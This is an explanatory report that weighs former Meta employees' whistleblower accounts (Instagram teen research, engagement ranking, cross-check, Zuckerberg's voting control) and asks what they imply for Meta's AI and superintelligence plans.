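# Whistleblower accounts of Meta's leadership and what they imply for its AI plans

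## Meta, its founder and the people who spoke out

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg founded it in 2004, and it was called Facebook until October 2021. The apps are free, and the company makes nearly all its money by selling advertising on them. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, reports 2025 revenue of $200.97 billion and operating profit of $83.28 billion, a margin of 41%. Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people used the apps each day in the third quarter of 2026. The company had 66,775 employees at the end of that quarter, 15% fewer than a year before.

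For the same quarter, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%, and operating profit of $13.0 billion, down 37%. Profit fell because of a single legal charge, for a settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers. Without it, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta is also spending heavily on AI. Its capital spending rose to $34.9 billion in the quarter, from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and it expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion.

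Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer from 2008 to 2022, was his deputy for most of the period the former employees describe. Joel Kaplan, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, joined in 2011 to run policy in Washington and took charge of all global affairs in January 2025. Adam Mosseri became head of Instagram in 2018. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, is the newest of these leaders. He joined in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

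Wang runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that trains the company's AI models. Meta says it aims to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. In August 2026 the company launched Muse, a personal AI agent, and in October it released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg calls its first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. A month later Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints. He added that this path was not inevitable, and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever."

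### The witnesses

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses alleged wrongdoing to the public, a regulator, Congress or a court. Six former Meta employees are the main witnesses. In the table, SEC stands for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that oversees what listed companies tell investors.

| Witness | Role | Years at Meta | Went public | Where | Documents |
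| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophie Zhang | Data scientist working on fake accounts and engagement | 2018–2020 | April 2021 | Press, then the UK Parliament | Yes |
| Frances Haugen | Lead product manager for civic misinformation, later counterespionage | 2019–2021 | September and October 2021 | Press, SEC, Congress | Yes, a very large set |
| Arturo Béjar | Engineering director, later a consultant on Instagram users' well-being | 2009–2015 and 2019–2021 | November 2023 | Press, Congress; in court in August 2026 | Yes, including his own emails to executives |
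| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Director of global public policy | 2011–2017 | March 2025 | SEC (2024, not public at the time), a book, Congress | Yes |
| Jason Sattizahn | Researcher, latterly on virtual reality | 2018–2024 | September 2025 | Press, Congress | Yes, as part of a group disclosure |
| Cayce Savage | Researcher on children's use of virtual reality | 2019–2023 | September 2025 | Press, Congress | Yes, as part of a group disclosure |

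Zhang spoke out about political manipulation through fake accounts, Haugen and Béjar mainly about harm to users, Wynn-Williams about Meta's dealings with China, and Sattizahn and Savage about the safety of children in virtual reality. Meta has disputed all of their accounts.

Haugen spoke within months of leaving, while Wynn-Williams published about eight years after her last day, so her recollections of conversations need more support from documents. The last of the six left in 2024, before Wang arrived in June 2025, and none of them can have seen Meta train Muse Wonder or decide how to test it. On AI, they can only offer evidence of the leadership's habits, and readers have to judge how far those habits carry over to Meta's AI work.

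### Four kinds of evidence

A whistleblower's account usually contains several kinds of evidence, sometimes within one answer. Haugen gave an example at her Senate hearing of 5 October 2021, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) reproduces. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the company's own research had found signs that children were addicted to Instagram. Haugen described an internal study of what the company called "problematic use". It counted people only if they reported both that they could not control their use and that it was materially harming their health or schoolwork. Among 14-year-olds, 5 to 6% reported both. She then said that "far more" than 5 to 6% were likely addicted.

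The 5 to 6% figure comes from an internal document, but "far more" is a witness's inference. She reasoned that it takes self-awareness to admit to both things, so a survey will miss people who lack it. That is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it, and self-reports can also overcount, for instance when a teenager blames an app for a bad year at school. She also used the word "addiction" for what the researchers had called problematic use. Quoting her whole answer as "Facebook's research" therefore presents her inference as if it came from the document.

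Even a genuine document shows only what staff measured or wrote on a certain date, not whether the measurement was sound or the leadership read it. The person who copied the files also chose which ones to copy. A week before Haugen appeared, Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, told the same subcommittee that the research was "not a bombshell". According to Senator Marsha Blackburn, the company had also released two of the studies itself and said that the *Wall Street Journal* had misreported them. The dispute over those two studies was therefore about what the numbers meant, not whether the documents were real.

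**Firsthand observation** is a different kind of evidence, and what it covers depends on the witness's job. Haugen testified that she repeatedly saw conflicts between the company's profits and users' safety. She worked on misinformation and then on counterespionage, not on teenagers, so her evidence about teenagers consists almost entirely of documents. Her statement that leaders would not fix the products because they had put "astronomical profits before people" is an inference about motive, even if she had good grounds for it.

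Béjar's evidence also needs to be separated into what he saw and how he explains it. On 19 August 2026 he testified for a group of states suing Meta, and NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) quotes him as saying that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver features for users' safety and well-being. As a former engineering director, he can report first-hand that proposals stalled, but his claim that they stalled because of a culture Zuckerberg created is an explanation of what he saw.

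**Findings by a jury or judge** carry more weight because the other side has had a chance to challenge the evidence. One recent case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Gerut reported that a New Mexico jury found more than 43 million violations, which exposed Meta to a penalty of nearly $220 billion, and that a judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October 2026. Meta plans to appeal, so the result is provisional, and it covers only the conduct in that case.

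Meta's settlement with the 48 states, worth about $18 billion, came in the same month as Béjar's testimony. The amount gives some indication of how much risk Meta's lawyers saw in continuing the case, but a settlement is not a legal finding, and it doesn't show which of his statements a jury would have believed.

### How Zuckerberg holds the votes

Haugen told the senators that Zuckerberg held over 55% of the votes and that "the buck stops" with him. Anyone can check the voting figure, because Meta has to publish it.

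Meta has dual-class shares. Class A shares trade on the stock exchange and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns almost all of them. A share of either class represents the same fraction of the company's value.

Suppose a company has 1,000 Class A shares with one vote each and 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the founder owns all of the Class B shares and no Class A. The founder and the outside shareholders then have 1,000 votes each, although the founder owns only one eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%. If one of the outsiders' Class A shares became a Class B share owned by the founder, the founder would win every vote, 1,010 to 999.

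In general, if the founder owns a fraction f of all shares and holds every Class B share, then

founder's share of votes = 10f / (10f + (1 − f)) = 10f / (1 + 9f).

This exceeds one half as soon as f exceeds 1/11.

Zuckerberg is well above that threshold. The figures below come from Meta's proxy statement and are as of 1 April 2026. The totals and percentages are calculated from them.

| | Class A shares | Class B shares | All shares | All votes |
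| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding | 2,196,045,588 | 342,377,716 | 2,538,423,304 | 5,619,822,748 |
| Zuckerberg | 639,347 | 341,823,978 | 342,463,325 | 3,418,879,127 |
| His portion | 0.03% | 99.8% | 13.5% | 60.8% |

So Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of the company and cast 60.8% of the votes. These figures include a few Class A shares that belong to a research organisation he and his wife founded. He votes those shares but has no financial interest in them, and excluding them does not change the rounded figures. By October 2026 his ownership had fallen to 13.4% and his share of the votes to 60.6%, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

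This majority lets Zuckerberg elect every director and defeat any proposal from other shareholders. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), an investor that asked for one vote per share, argued that the structure has "insulated management from accountability". Meta's board replied that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that the board provides robust independent oversight. Meta classified eleven of the twelve directors standing for election in 2026 as independent, though none of them could have won a seat against Zuckerberg's vote.

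Two things can reduce Zuckerberg's voting majority. When Meta issues new Class A shares, to pay staff or raise money, his portion of the votes shrinks. On the April figures, it could have issued about 1.2 billion more, over half the number that already existed, before he fell to 50%. His majority is more sensitive to his own sales, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when he sells it and loses nine of its ten votes. Selling roughly 111 million shares, close to a third of his holding, would have left him with 9.1% of the company and 50% of the votes, the same tie as in the example.

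Share buybacks, by contrast, raise Zuckerberg's voting power by taking Class A shares off the market. Gerut credits them with helping to lift it from 53.7% in 2013 to its present level. But Meta hasn't bought back any shares for four quarters, because it wants the cash for AI.

Meta therefore proposed a third class of shares, Class C, with no votes. Under the plan in Meta's *Information Statement* (2026), every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each share already held. Meta could then use Class C shares to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies without diluting anyone's votes. Zuckerberg could sell a fifth of his new shares at once, which would also help him pay a wealth tax proposed in California. He could sell the rest only alongside an equal number of voting shares. Selling only that first fifth would reduce his ownership to about 12% without changing his voting power.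 Because Meta could keep issuing Class C shares, the one-eleventh floor would no longer apply, and he could in principle keep a majority of the votes with a stake much smaller than 9.1%.

Meta's adoption of the plan is a fair example of founder control. On 20 October 2026, seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes between them, approved it by written consent. Delaware law and the company's charter required no other shareholder approval, so Meta held no meeting and asked no other shareholders to vote.

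Some of the other shareholders sued a week later. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reports their claims that Zuckerberg "bullied" the three directors who negotiated with him, partly by threatening to leave California, and that those directors were not independent of him. Meta's filing, made before the suit, describes the three as disinterested and independent and their recommendation as unanimous. The bullying is an untested allegation, but the account of the bargaining is better supported because the plaintiffs took it from Meta's filing. Zuckerberg first asked for 20 Class C shares per existing share plus a pay package, the committee called that "excessive", and they agreed on one Class C share per existing share.

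In November Meta put the new share structure on hold (dpa-AFX, *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis*, 2026). According to Dobler's *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (2026), the amended charter is still due to take effect on 19 January 2027, but Meta will issue no Class C shares during the Delaware lawsuits, which are set for trial in April 2027. The delay does not affect the Class B shares or the voting majority they carry.

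## 2021: Frances Haugen's documents on product harms

Frances Haugen joined Meta in 2019 to work on misinformation, after someone close to her had become radicalised online. She told the Senate that she gave up on reform from within when Meta dissolved Civic Integrity, her election safety group, after the November 2020 US election. Meta said it had spread the group's duties across other teams. In the spring of 2021, her last months at the company, she used her phone to photograph tens of thousands of pages of documents on her work computer's screen. She needed no special access to them, and testified that the research on teenagers was "freely available to anyone in the company".

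Haugen gave the documents to Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories from them on 13 September 2021. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC and gave redacted copies of the documents to Congress. She revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified in the Senate two days later. Later that month, other news organisations obtained the redacted copies and published their own stories, including CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

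### Instagram and teenagers

The most quoted line in the documents is the headline of a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported it on 14 September. Meta responded with a post by its head of research, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), and then released two slide decks with its own notes on every slide. The headline is hard to interpret without these notes, which explain how the survey worked.

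According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the survey covered Instagram users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65, and staff shared the results internally in November 2019. Over 10,000 adults and fewer than 4,000 teenagers answered. It worked in three steps:

1. Each person got six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a list of 22 "hard life moments" such as loneliness or poor sleep. The questions asked whether the person had experienced the problem anywhere in the past 30 days, not whether Instagram had played a part.
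2. Anyone who said yes at least once went on to a set of follow-up questions about one of those problems.
3. The follow-up asked whether Instagram had made that problem better, made it worse or had no impact.

The "one in three" figure is therefore a share of the girls who had already reported a body-image problem and were then asked about it in the survey. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered that question. The table gives Raychoudhury's published results for girls. The "worse" figures for body image and suicidal thoughts are calculated by subtracting the other two answers from the total.

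| Problem the girl reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

Most of the girls said that Instagram helped with sadness and loneliness. More girls chose "better" than "worse" on 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, all except body image, and more boys chose "better" on all 12.

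Meta's objection about sample size holds for this survey. With fewer than 150 answers, the widely reported third amounts to fewer than 50 girls. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, and Meta did not sample at random or adjust for the people who ignored the survey. Michigan Public (2021) made the same criticism. It also reported that large peer-reviewed studies have found few correlations between young people's media use and their well-being, results that the psychologist Candice Odgers described as "mostly null."

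Raychoudhury also complained that the *Journal* had presented a third of affected girls as a third of all girls, but this complaint is weaker. The words "one in three teen girls" were Meta's own, and the *Journal*'s sentence went on to say that the slide summarised research about girls "who experience the issues". It was mostly later accounts that left out this condition. CNN, for example, reported that 13.5% of "teen girls on Instagram" say the platform makes suicidal thoughts worse. That figure is almost certainly the 13% in the table, which applies only to girls who already had such thoughts.

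The *Journal*'s most alarming numbers came from a different study, which staff circulated in October 2019. It combined interviews and focus groups with a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers. One slide showed that among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to Instagram. In its notes on that deck, Facebook said the chart left out everyone who had reported problems but said none began on Instagram. That omission alone roughly doubled the percentages, so better figures would be about 3% and 6 or 7%. Only 16 respondents, 0.6% of the whole sample, said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram.

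This correction is sound, though 16 out of 2,605 isn't obviously reassuring for an app that about 22 million American teenagers opened each day. We can't estimate from the survey how many of those millions are affected, because it reached only users with working email addresses on file and did not sample them at random. The same omission probably inflates another of the *Journal*'s figures, that over 40% of users who felt "unattractive" said the feeling began on the app.

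The *Journal* also quoted a statement from the focus groups that teens blamed Instagram, "unprompted", for rising anxiety and depression. Meta had recruited those 40 teenagers because they were struggling. The moderators' guide also included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so "unprompted" is doubtful.

The most important objection is that the research can't establish cause. Participants in both studies reported what they thought Instagram did to them, and such self-reports can err in either direction, as with the figures on problematic use. Meta is right that these answers can't show that Instagram harms anyone, but they can't show that it helps anyone either. Meta's "11 of 12" comes from the same small, self-selected groups. Raychoudhury wrote that the research "demonstrated" that many teens feel helped, which is true, but it demonstrated in the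 same sense that others feel worse.

The objections don't cover everything Haugen disclosed. Wells and colleagues also describe 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people, which Meta matched with its own records of how long each person spent on Instagram and what they saw. Small samples and faulty memories of screen time are much less of a problem in these surveys. Haugen also told the senators that Meta's staff had set up an account interested in healthy recipes, and that Instagram's recommendations had quickly led it to material promoting anorexia. Senator Blumenthal's office got a similar result with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl who followed a few accounts on dieting and eating disorders. Such tests show what the algorithm recommends without relying on self-reports, but not how often real teenagers are led to similar material or how it affects them.

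Meta had also run an experiment, called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts. Teenagers in focus groups had said that the counts made them anxious. But in a 2020 slide for Zuckerberg, staff wrote, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Executives still argued for a launch, partly because they thought press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. In May 2021, Meta gave users the option to hide likes.

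Haugen called this duplicity. The executives' discussion supports her on their motive, but Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said publicly at the launch that the feature hadn't changed much about how people felt. The company also had many ideas besides Daisy. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), an academic reading of the documents, counts 70 distinct recommendations in the internal studies it covers.

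#### What Meta told the public

Whatever the surveys were worth, Haugen's other charge was that Meta concealed them, and here the evidence is better. The order of events, from the *Journal*'s account, is:

- In January 2020 Mosseri and his staff briefed Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who studies social media and teenagers. Haidt said that nobody suggested to him that Meta had internal research showing a problem.
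- During 2020 staff cited the research in a presentation to Zuckerberg.
- In March 2021 a congressional hearing asked Zuckerberg about children's mental health. He replied that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental-health benefits".
- In May 2021 Mosseri told reporters that research he had seen suggested the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".
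- In August 2021 Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn asked Zuckerberg to release the internal research. Meta sent six pages with none of it, and told them that it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion.

Zuckerberg's answer in March was selective rather than false. Outside studies and many of Meta's own respondents did report benefits, but his staff had also told him about the bad results. Meta argues that exploratory research for product teams is easy to misread, and what happened to the "one in three" slide tends to support this. But Meta released two annotated decks only on 29 September, two weeks after the *Journal* had published the findings, and it could have sent the senators the slides with the same notes in August.

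As a compromise, Haugen proposed letting Meta keep research private for a year or 18 months before publishing it. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University also wanted the company to open its data. Meta's executives liked to cite his studies because they found little link between social media and depression, but he told the *Journal* that without the company's data, "we can't study the active ingredient."

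### Ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed, the posts users see on opening the app, would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, found in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

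Meta called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Every response to a post earned points:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, a reshare without text, or a reply to an invitation
- 30 points for a significant comment, a message, a significant reshare or an RSVP to an event

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Leaving those out, a post with L likes, R reactions and C significant comments scores

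MSI = L + 5R + 30C.

Suppose one user posts a wedding photo and another posts an attack on a political party. This example uses Meta's weights with invented numbers.

| | Points each | Wedding photo | Points | Political attack | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 1 | 400 | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 hearts | 100 | 60 angry faces | 300 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 150 | 40 | 1,200 |
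| Total | | 425 responses | 650 | 130 responses | 1,530 |

The attack gets less than a third as many responses but more than twice the score. The formula gives an insult the same 30 points as a paragraph of congratulations if both count as significant comments. Haugen told the senators that the measure "didn't care if you bullied someone". A feed designed to achieve a high MSI will therefore tend to favour posts that people argue about.

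Publishers noticed the change within months. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Meta in the autumn of 2018 about a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. In April 2019, two Meta researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain because it had lost traffic, and the party's figure is its own estimate. But Meta's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts.

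The change also did some of what Zuckerberg had promised. Time spent on Facebook fell, and users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. In tests in August 2018, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when Meta surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

#### The fixes and Zuckerberg's decision

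In April 2019 a data scientist proposed showing fewer "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Staff later focused on a part of the algorithm they called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if the algorithm predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening downstream MSI for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Meta made that change in the spring of 2020.

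Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. Her April 2020 memo to colleagues is the closest thing in Haugen's documents to a record of him choosing between safety and engagement. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing the idea, she added, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

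Haugen's account to the senators was harsher than Stepanov's. She said Zuckerberg had refused to remove downstream MSI even in countries at risk of violence "if it had any impact" on the metric. Stepanov's word was "material", which allows for a small loss. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Meta was already making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, when Stepanov met Zuckerberg. Haugen may have been relying on other pages, but judging by the evidence the *Journal* published, her summary overstates the refusal.

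The decision is significant even in Stepanov's milder wording. Zuckerberg's staff had told him that this part of the algorithm spread false and divisive posts, and he would allow a wider fix only if it did not reduce engagement much. His reason is less clear. Haugen said her best theory, worked out with Horwitz, was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI, but she stressed that this was only their interpretation.

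Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the *Journal*: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the data scientists had claimed only that the change rewarded angry and misleading posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, answered more directly. He said any optimisation will get exploited in some ways, which is why Meta had a team to find and reduce the problems. That is a fair description of engineering at this scale, but in April 2020 that team had found a problem and asked for a fix. In August 2021 Meta said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits, which is close to what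 the data scientists had argued two years earlier.

Some of the fixes Haugen favoured do not require anyone to judge what a post says. One would limit a chain of reshares to two steps. If Alice posts something, Bob reshares it and Carole reshares it from Bob, Dan could pass it on only by copying and pasting. In written answers that the Senate Commerce Committee published, Haugen said, without naming a study, that this would reduce misinformation about as much as Meta's entire outside fact-checking programme.

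### Separate rules for prominent users

The *Journal*'s first story from the documents was about a programme called cross-check, or XCheck. Zuckerberg had said publicly that Meta's standards applied to everyone, whatever their status or fame. The *Journal* reported, in a passage quoted by Election Law Blog, that XCheck began as a quality check before Meta acted against celebrities, politicians or journalists, but grew to shield millions of users from normal enforcement. Some were "whitelisted", meaning Meta did not enforce its rules against them at all. For others, it withheld penalties until an employee had reviewed the post, and often nobody did. XCheck covered close to six million people, according to the headline of Pixel Envy's *Nearly Six Million High-Profile Facebook Users Are Effectively Exempt From Platform Rules*.

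There is a reasonable case for a second look, because if Meta's software wrongly deletes a head of government's post, or a news agency's photograph of a war, the mistake affects far more people than an ordinary one. Stone made this argument in Meta's defence. He also said that the company had already identified the programme's faults and was working on them. The documents support that statement, since an internal review in 2019 had found the favouritism widespread and impossible to defend in public. But Stone's argument only justifies delaying a penalty for a second look. It doesn't justify whitelisting, which cancels the penalty.

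Meta's statements to its Oversight Board are a separate problem. Meta created and funds the Board, a group of outside experts who rule on disputed decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. After reviewing Donald Trump's suspension in early 2021, the Board asked Meta to explain cross-check to the public. Meta answered that the system affected only a small number of decisions.

After the *Journal*'s story, the Board looked at the matter again and concluded in October 2021 that Meta had not been fully open with it. The Board said that Meta had mentioned cross-check in the Trump case only when asked whether his page had gone through ordinary moderation. Meta conceded that its phrase could mislead, explaining that the number seemed small to teams who handle millions of decisions a day. It then asked the Board to review the whole programme. In December 2022 the Board concluded that cross-check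 appeared to serve Meta's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights, and Meta accepted many of the Board's recommendations.

This is the best established of the three findings. The Oversight Board, an outside body, compared what Meta had told it with what the documents showed, and Meta admitted the discrepancy. The finding doesn't depend on a survey or on a theory of how algorithms affect people. The Board is not a court, and it is funded by Meta, but that funding if anything makes its criticism of the company more credible.

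### What Haugen said about the leadership

Haugen generalised from these cases in her *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), telling the Senate that Meta "consistently" resolved conflicts between its profits and people's safety in favour of profit. At the hearing she added that it did so whenever safety threatened even a tenth of a percent of user sessions. She also said, "There is no one currently holding Mark accountable but himself." That is accurate as far as shareholders are concerned, because Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes.

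"Consistently" is too strong. According to the documents, Meta weakened downstream MSI for politics and health. According to Haugen, it also made Facebook "less viral" before the 2020 election, restored the old settings afterwards, and brought the measures back on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol. She testified that Meta had said the pre-election measures raised free speech issues, but she thought it wanted the growth back. Whatever its reason for lifting them, Meta did sometimes accept a trade-off, at least for a while.

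Haugen's account of how Meta made its decisions is more careful than her slogans. She said that she didn't think Meta had ever "set out to make a destructive platform". She described a flat organisation that ran on metrics, where staff who raised a metric did well. The teams working on growth had little contact with those working on harm, so a new growth project often undid a safety measure that someone else had fought for. "The metrics make the decision," she testified, but she added that letting them do so is itself a decision, for which the chief executive is responsible. She told Senator Rick Scott that, given their incentives, Meta's people "did the best they could". That December, she told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021) that Meta "may not cause all of these problems" but had made them worse.

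Haugen saw some of this firsthand. She testified that her counterespionage team could handle only about a third of the cases it knew of. Better detection would have produced more cases that nobody had time for, so staff had a reason not to look. This failing is different from suppressing research and perhaps more common in large companies.

Meta's public response on the day of the hearing was partly about Haugen herself. *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does* (McGregor, 2021) quotes the spokeswoman Lena Pietsch, who said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question. These points limit what Haugen can say about executives' motives, and she had acknowledged a similar limit on what she could say about teenagers. They have no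 bearing on slides that other employees wrote or on Stepanov's notes of a meeting with Zuckerberg.

Zuckerberg replied that evening, 5 October 2021, in a post that did not name her. He wrote that the idea that Meta puts profit before safety and well-being was "just not true", and that most employees would not recognise the "false picture" of the company. He said he knew of no technology company that "sets out to build products that make people angry or depressed", and that moral, business and product incentives all pointed the other way. He also promised to make more of Meta's research public.

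Zuckerberg was therefore denying an intent that Haugen had not alleged. They disagreed about incentives. Zuckerberg has a point about the long run, since people may leave an app that makes them miserable. Haugen agreed, citing internal research in which users without the usual safety protections used Facebook less. But a company can have a long-run interest in safety and still reject a fix because of this year's numbers. Stepanov's memo describes such a decision, which Zuckerberg's post did not mention.

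### What became of the SEC complaints

The SEC polices what companies tell investors, so Haugen's complaints had to allege that Meta had misled its shareholders about harms such as Instagram's effect on teenagers, not just that the harms existed. She made the same charge in her Senate statement, listing shareholders among those from whom the leadership "keeps vital information".

To win a case, the SEC would have had to show that Meta's statements were misleading and that the omitted facts would have mattered to a reasonable investor. An exchange at the hearing shows how hard it can be to prove that a statement is misleading. Haugen said that Meta's talking points for advertisers claimed it took down all the hate speech it found, while its own research estimated that it caught only 3 to 5%. If the research is right, the claim gives a false impression, but it is literally true because it covers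 only the hate speech Meta found. Meta responded that the share removed was the wrong measure. It preferred to count how often users saw hate speech, which it put at about five in every 10,000 views.

No enforcement action based on the complaints has become public. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and seldom explains why it has dropped one, so the lack of public action is weak evidence about whether Haugen was right. Her claim that Meta deceived its investors remains an allegation. Her evidence about teenagers figured in lawsuits that states and families brought under other laws.

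## 2021 to 2025: Safety staff who spoke after Haugen

On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified in the Senate, Arturo Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about teenagers' bad experiences on Instagram. Fortune (2023) reports that he also described what had happened to his own daughter. From 2009 to 2015, Béjar had run Protect & Care, the group responsible for users' safety and security, and had reviewed its work with Zuckerberg and Sandberg every six months.

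His daughter was also the reason he returned in 2019, as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told the Senate that she and her friends had faced unwanted sexual advances and harassment on social media since they were 14, with little or no help from the apps. He said that almost everything his old group had built for teenagers was gone and that nobody on the new team knew about the old group's research.

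### Béjar's survey and his email

Béjar's best-known figures come from the Bad Emotional Experience Feedback (BEEF) survey, which asked Instagram users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, says his team created it and gives the sample as "238,00" users, presumably a misprint for 238,000. That is far more than the few thousand teenagers behind the "one in three" slide. BEEF's questions were also easier to answer, because users had to recall events such as an unwanted advance, whereas the teenagers had to judge whether Instagram had made a problem worse.

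Among users aged 13 to 15, the first results were:

- 39.4% had compared themselves negatively with others
- 24.4% had received unwanted advances
- 21.8% had been the target of bullying

The research team later cut the figure for unwanted advances to 13%. A correction that large is a reason for caution about the other two rates, which came from the same initial data. Still, 13% is about one in eight in a single week. The figure doesn't separate advances by adults from advances by classmates. Béjar called this "likely the largest-scale sexual harassment of teens to have ever happened", but nobody can check that claim.

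The email also explained why so little of this reached Meta's moderators. According to the surveys, 51% of users had a bad experience on Instagram each week. Of those users, 1% reported the offending content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. So out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience and about 100 would see the content removed.

#### Why Meta's public figures were lower

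Meta's public enforcement reports rely on a measure it calls prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks its rules. For hate speech, Meta put it at five in every 10,000 views. Béjar said that executives used such numbers in public even though their own surveys showed far more harm.

Much of the gap is arithmetic. Prevalence counts views, while the survey counted people over a week. If a fraction p of all views are of harmful posts, and a user sees n posts a week, then

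chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n,

assuming that harmful posts are spread evenly among users. Take Meta's hate speech figure, p = 0.0005, and suppose a user sees 100 posts a day, or 700 a week. The chance is then about 30%. "Five in 10,000 views" and "three users in ten every week" can both be true of the same app.

Counting people instead of views would not close the gap, because prevalence covers only content that breaks Meta's rules. In Béjar's first period at the company, well over 90% of what users reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to his staff. A photograph of a party can hurt a classmate who wasn't invited, and no moderator could tell. A count of posts will also miss unwanted advances sent in private messages.

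Prevalence is a reasonable way to judge how well Meta enforces its rules, but it doesn't measure how often teenagers are harassed. The survey addresses that question better, but it is a weaker test of enforcement because it counts many experiences that Meta couldn't prevent by deleting something. To address such experiences, Béjar wanted teenagers to be able to flag unwanted contact and say why it was unwanted. He wanted senders to get private feedback, because 90% of people whose posts were reported said they hadn't meant to upset anyone. He also wanted companies to publish survey results, perhaps alongside their quarterly earnings.

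#### The executives' replies

According to Béjar, Sandberg replied with sympathy for his daughter but proposed no action, and Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg never answered, which Béjar found unusual after years of prompt replies. Two years later, Béjar said, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way to mark an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

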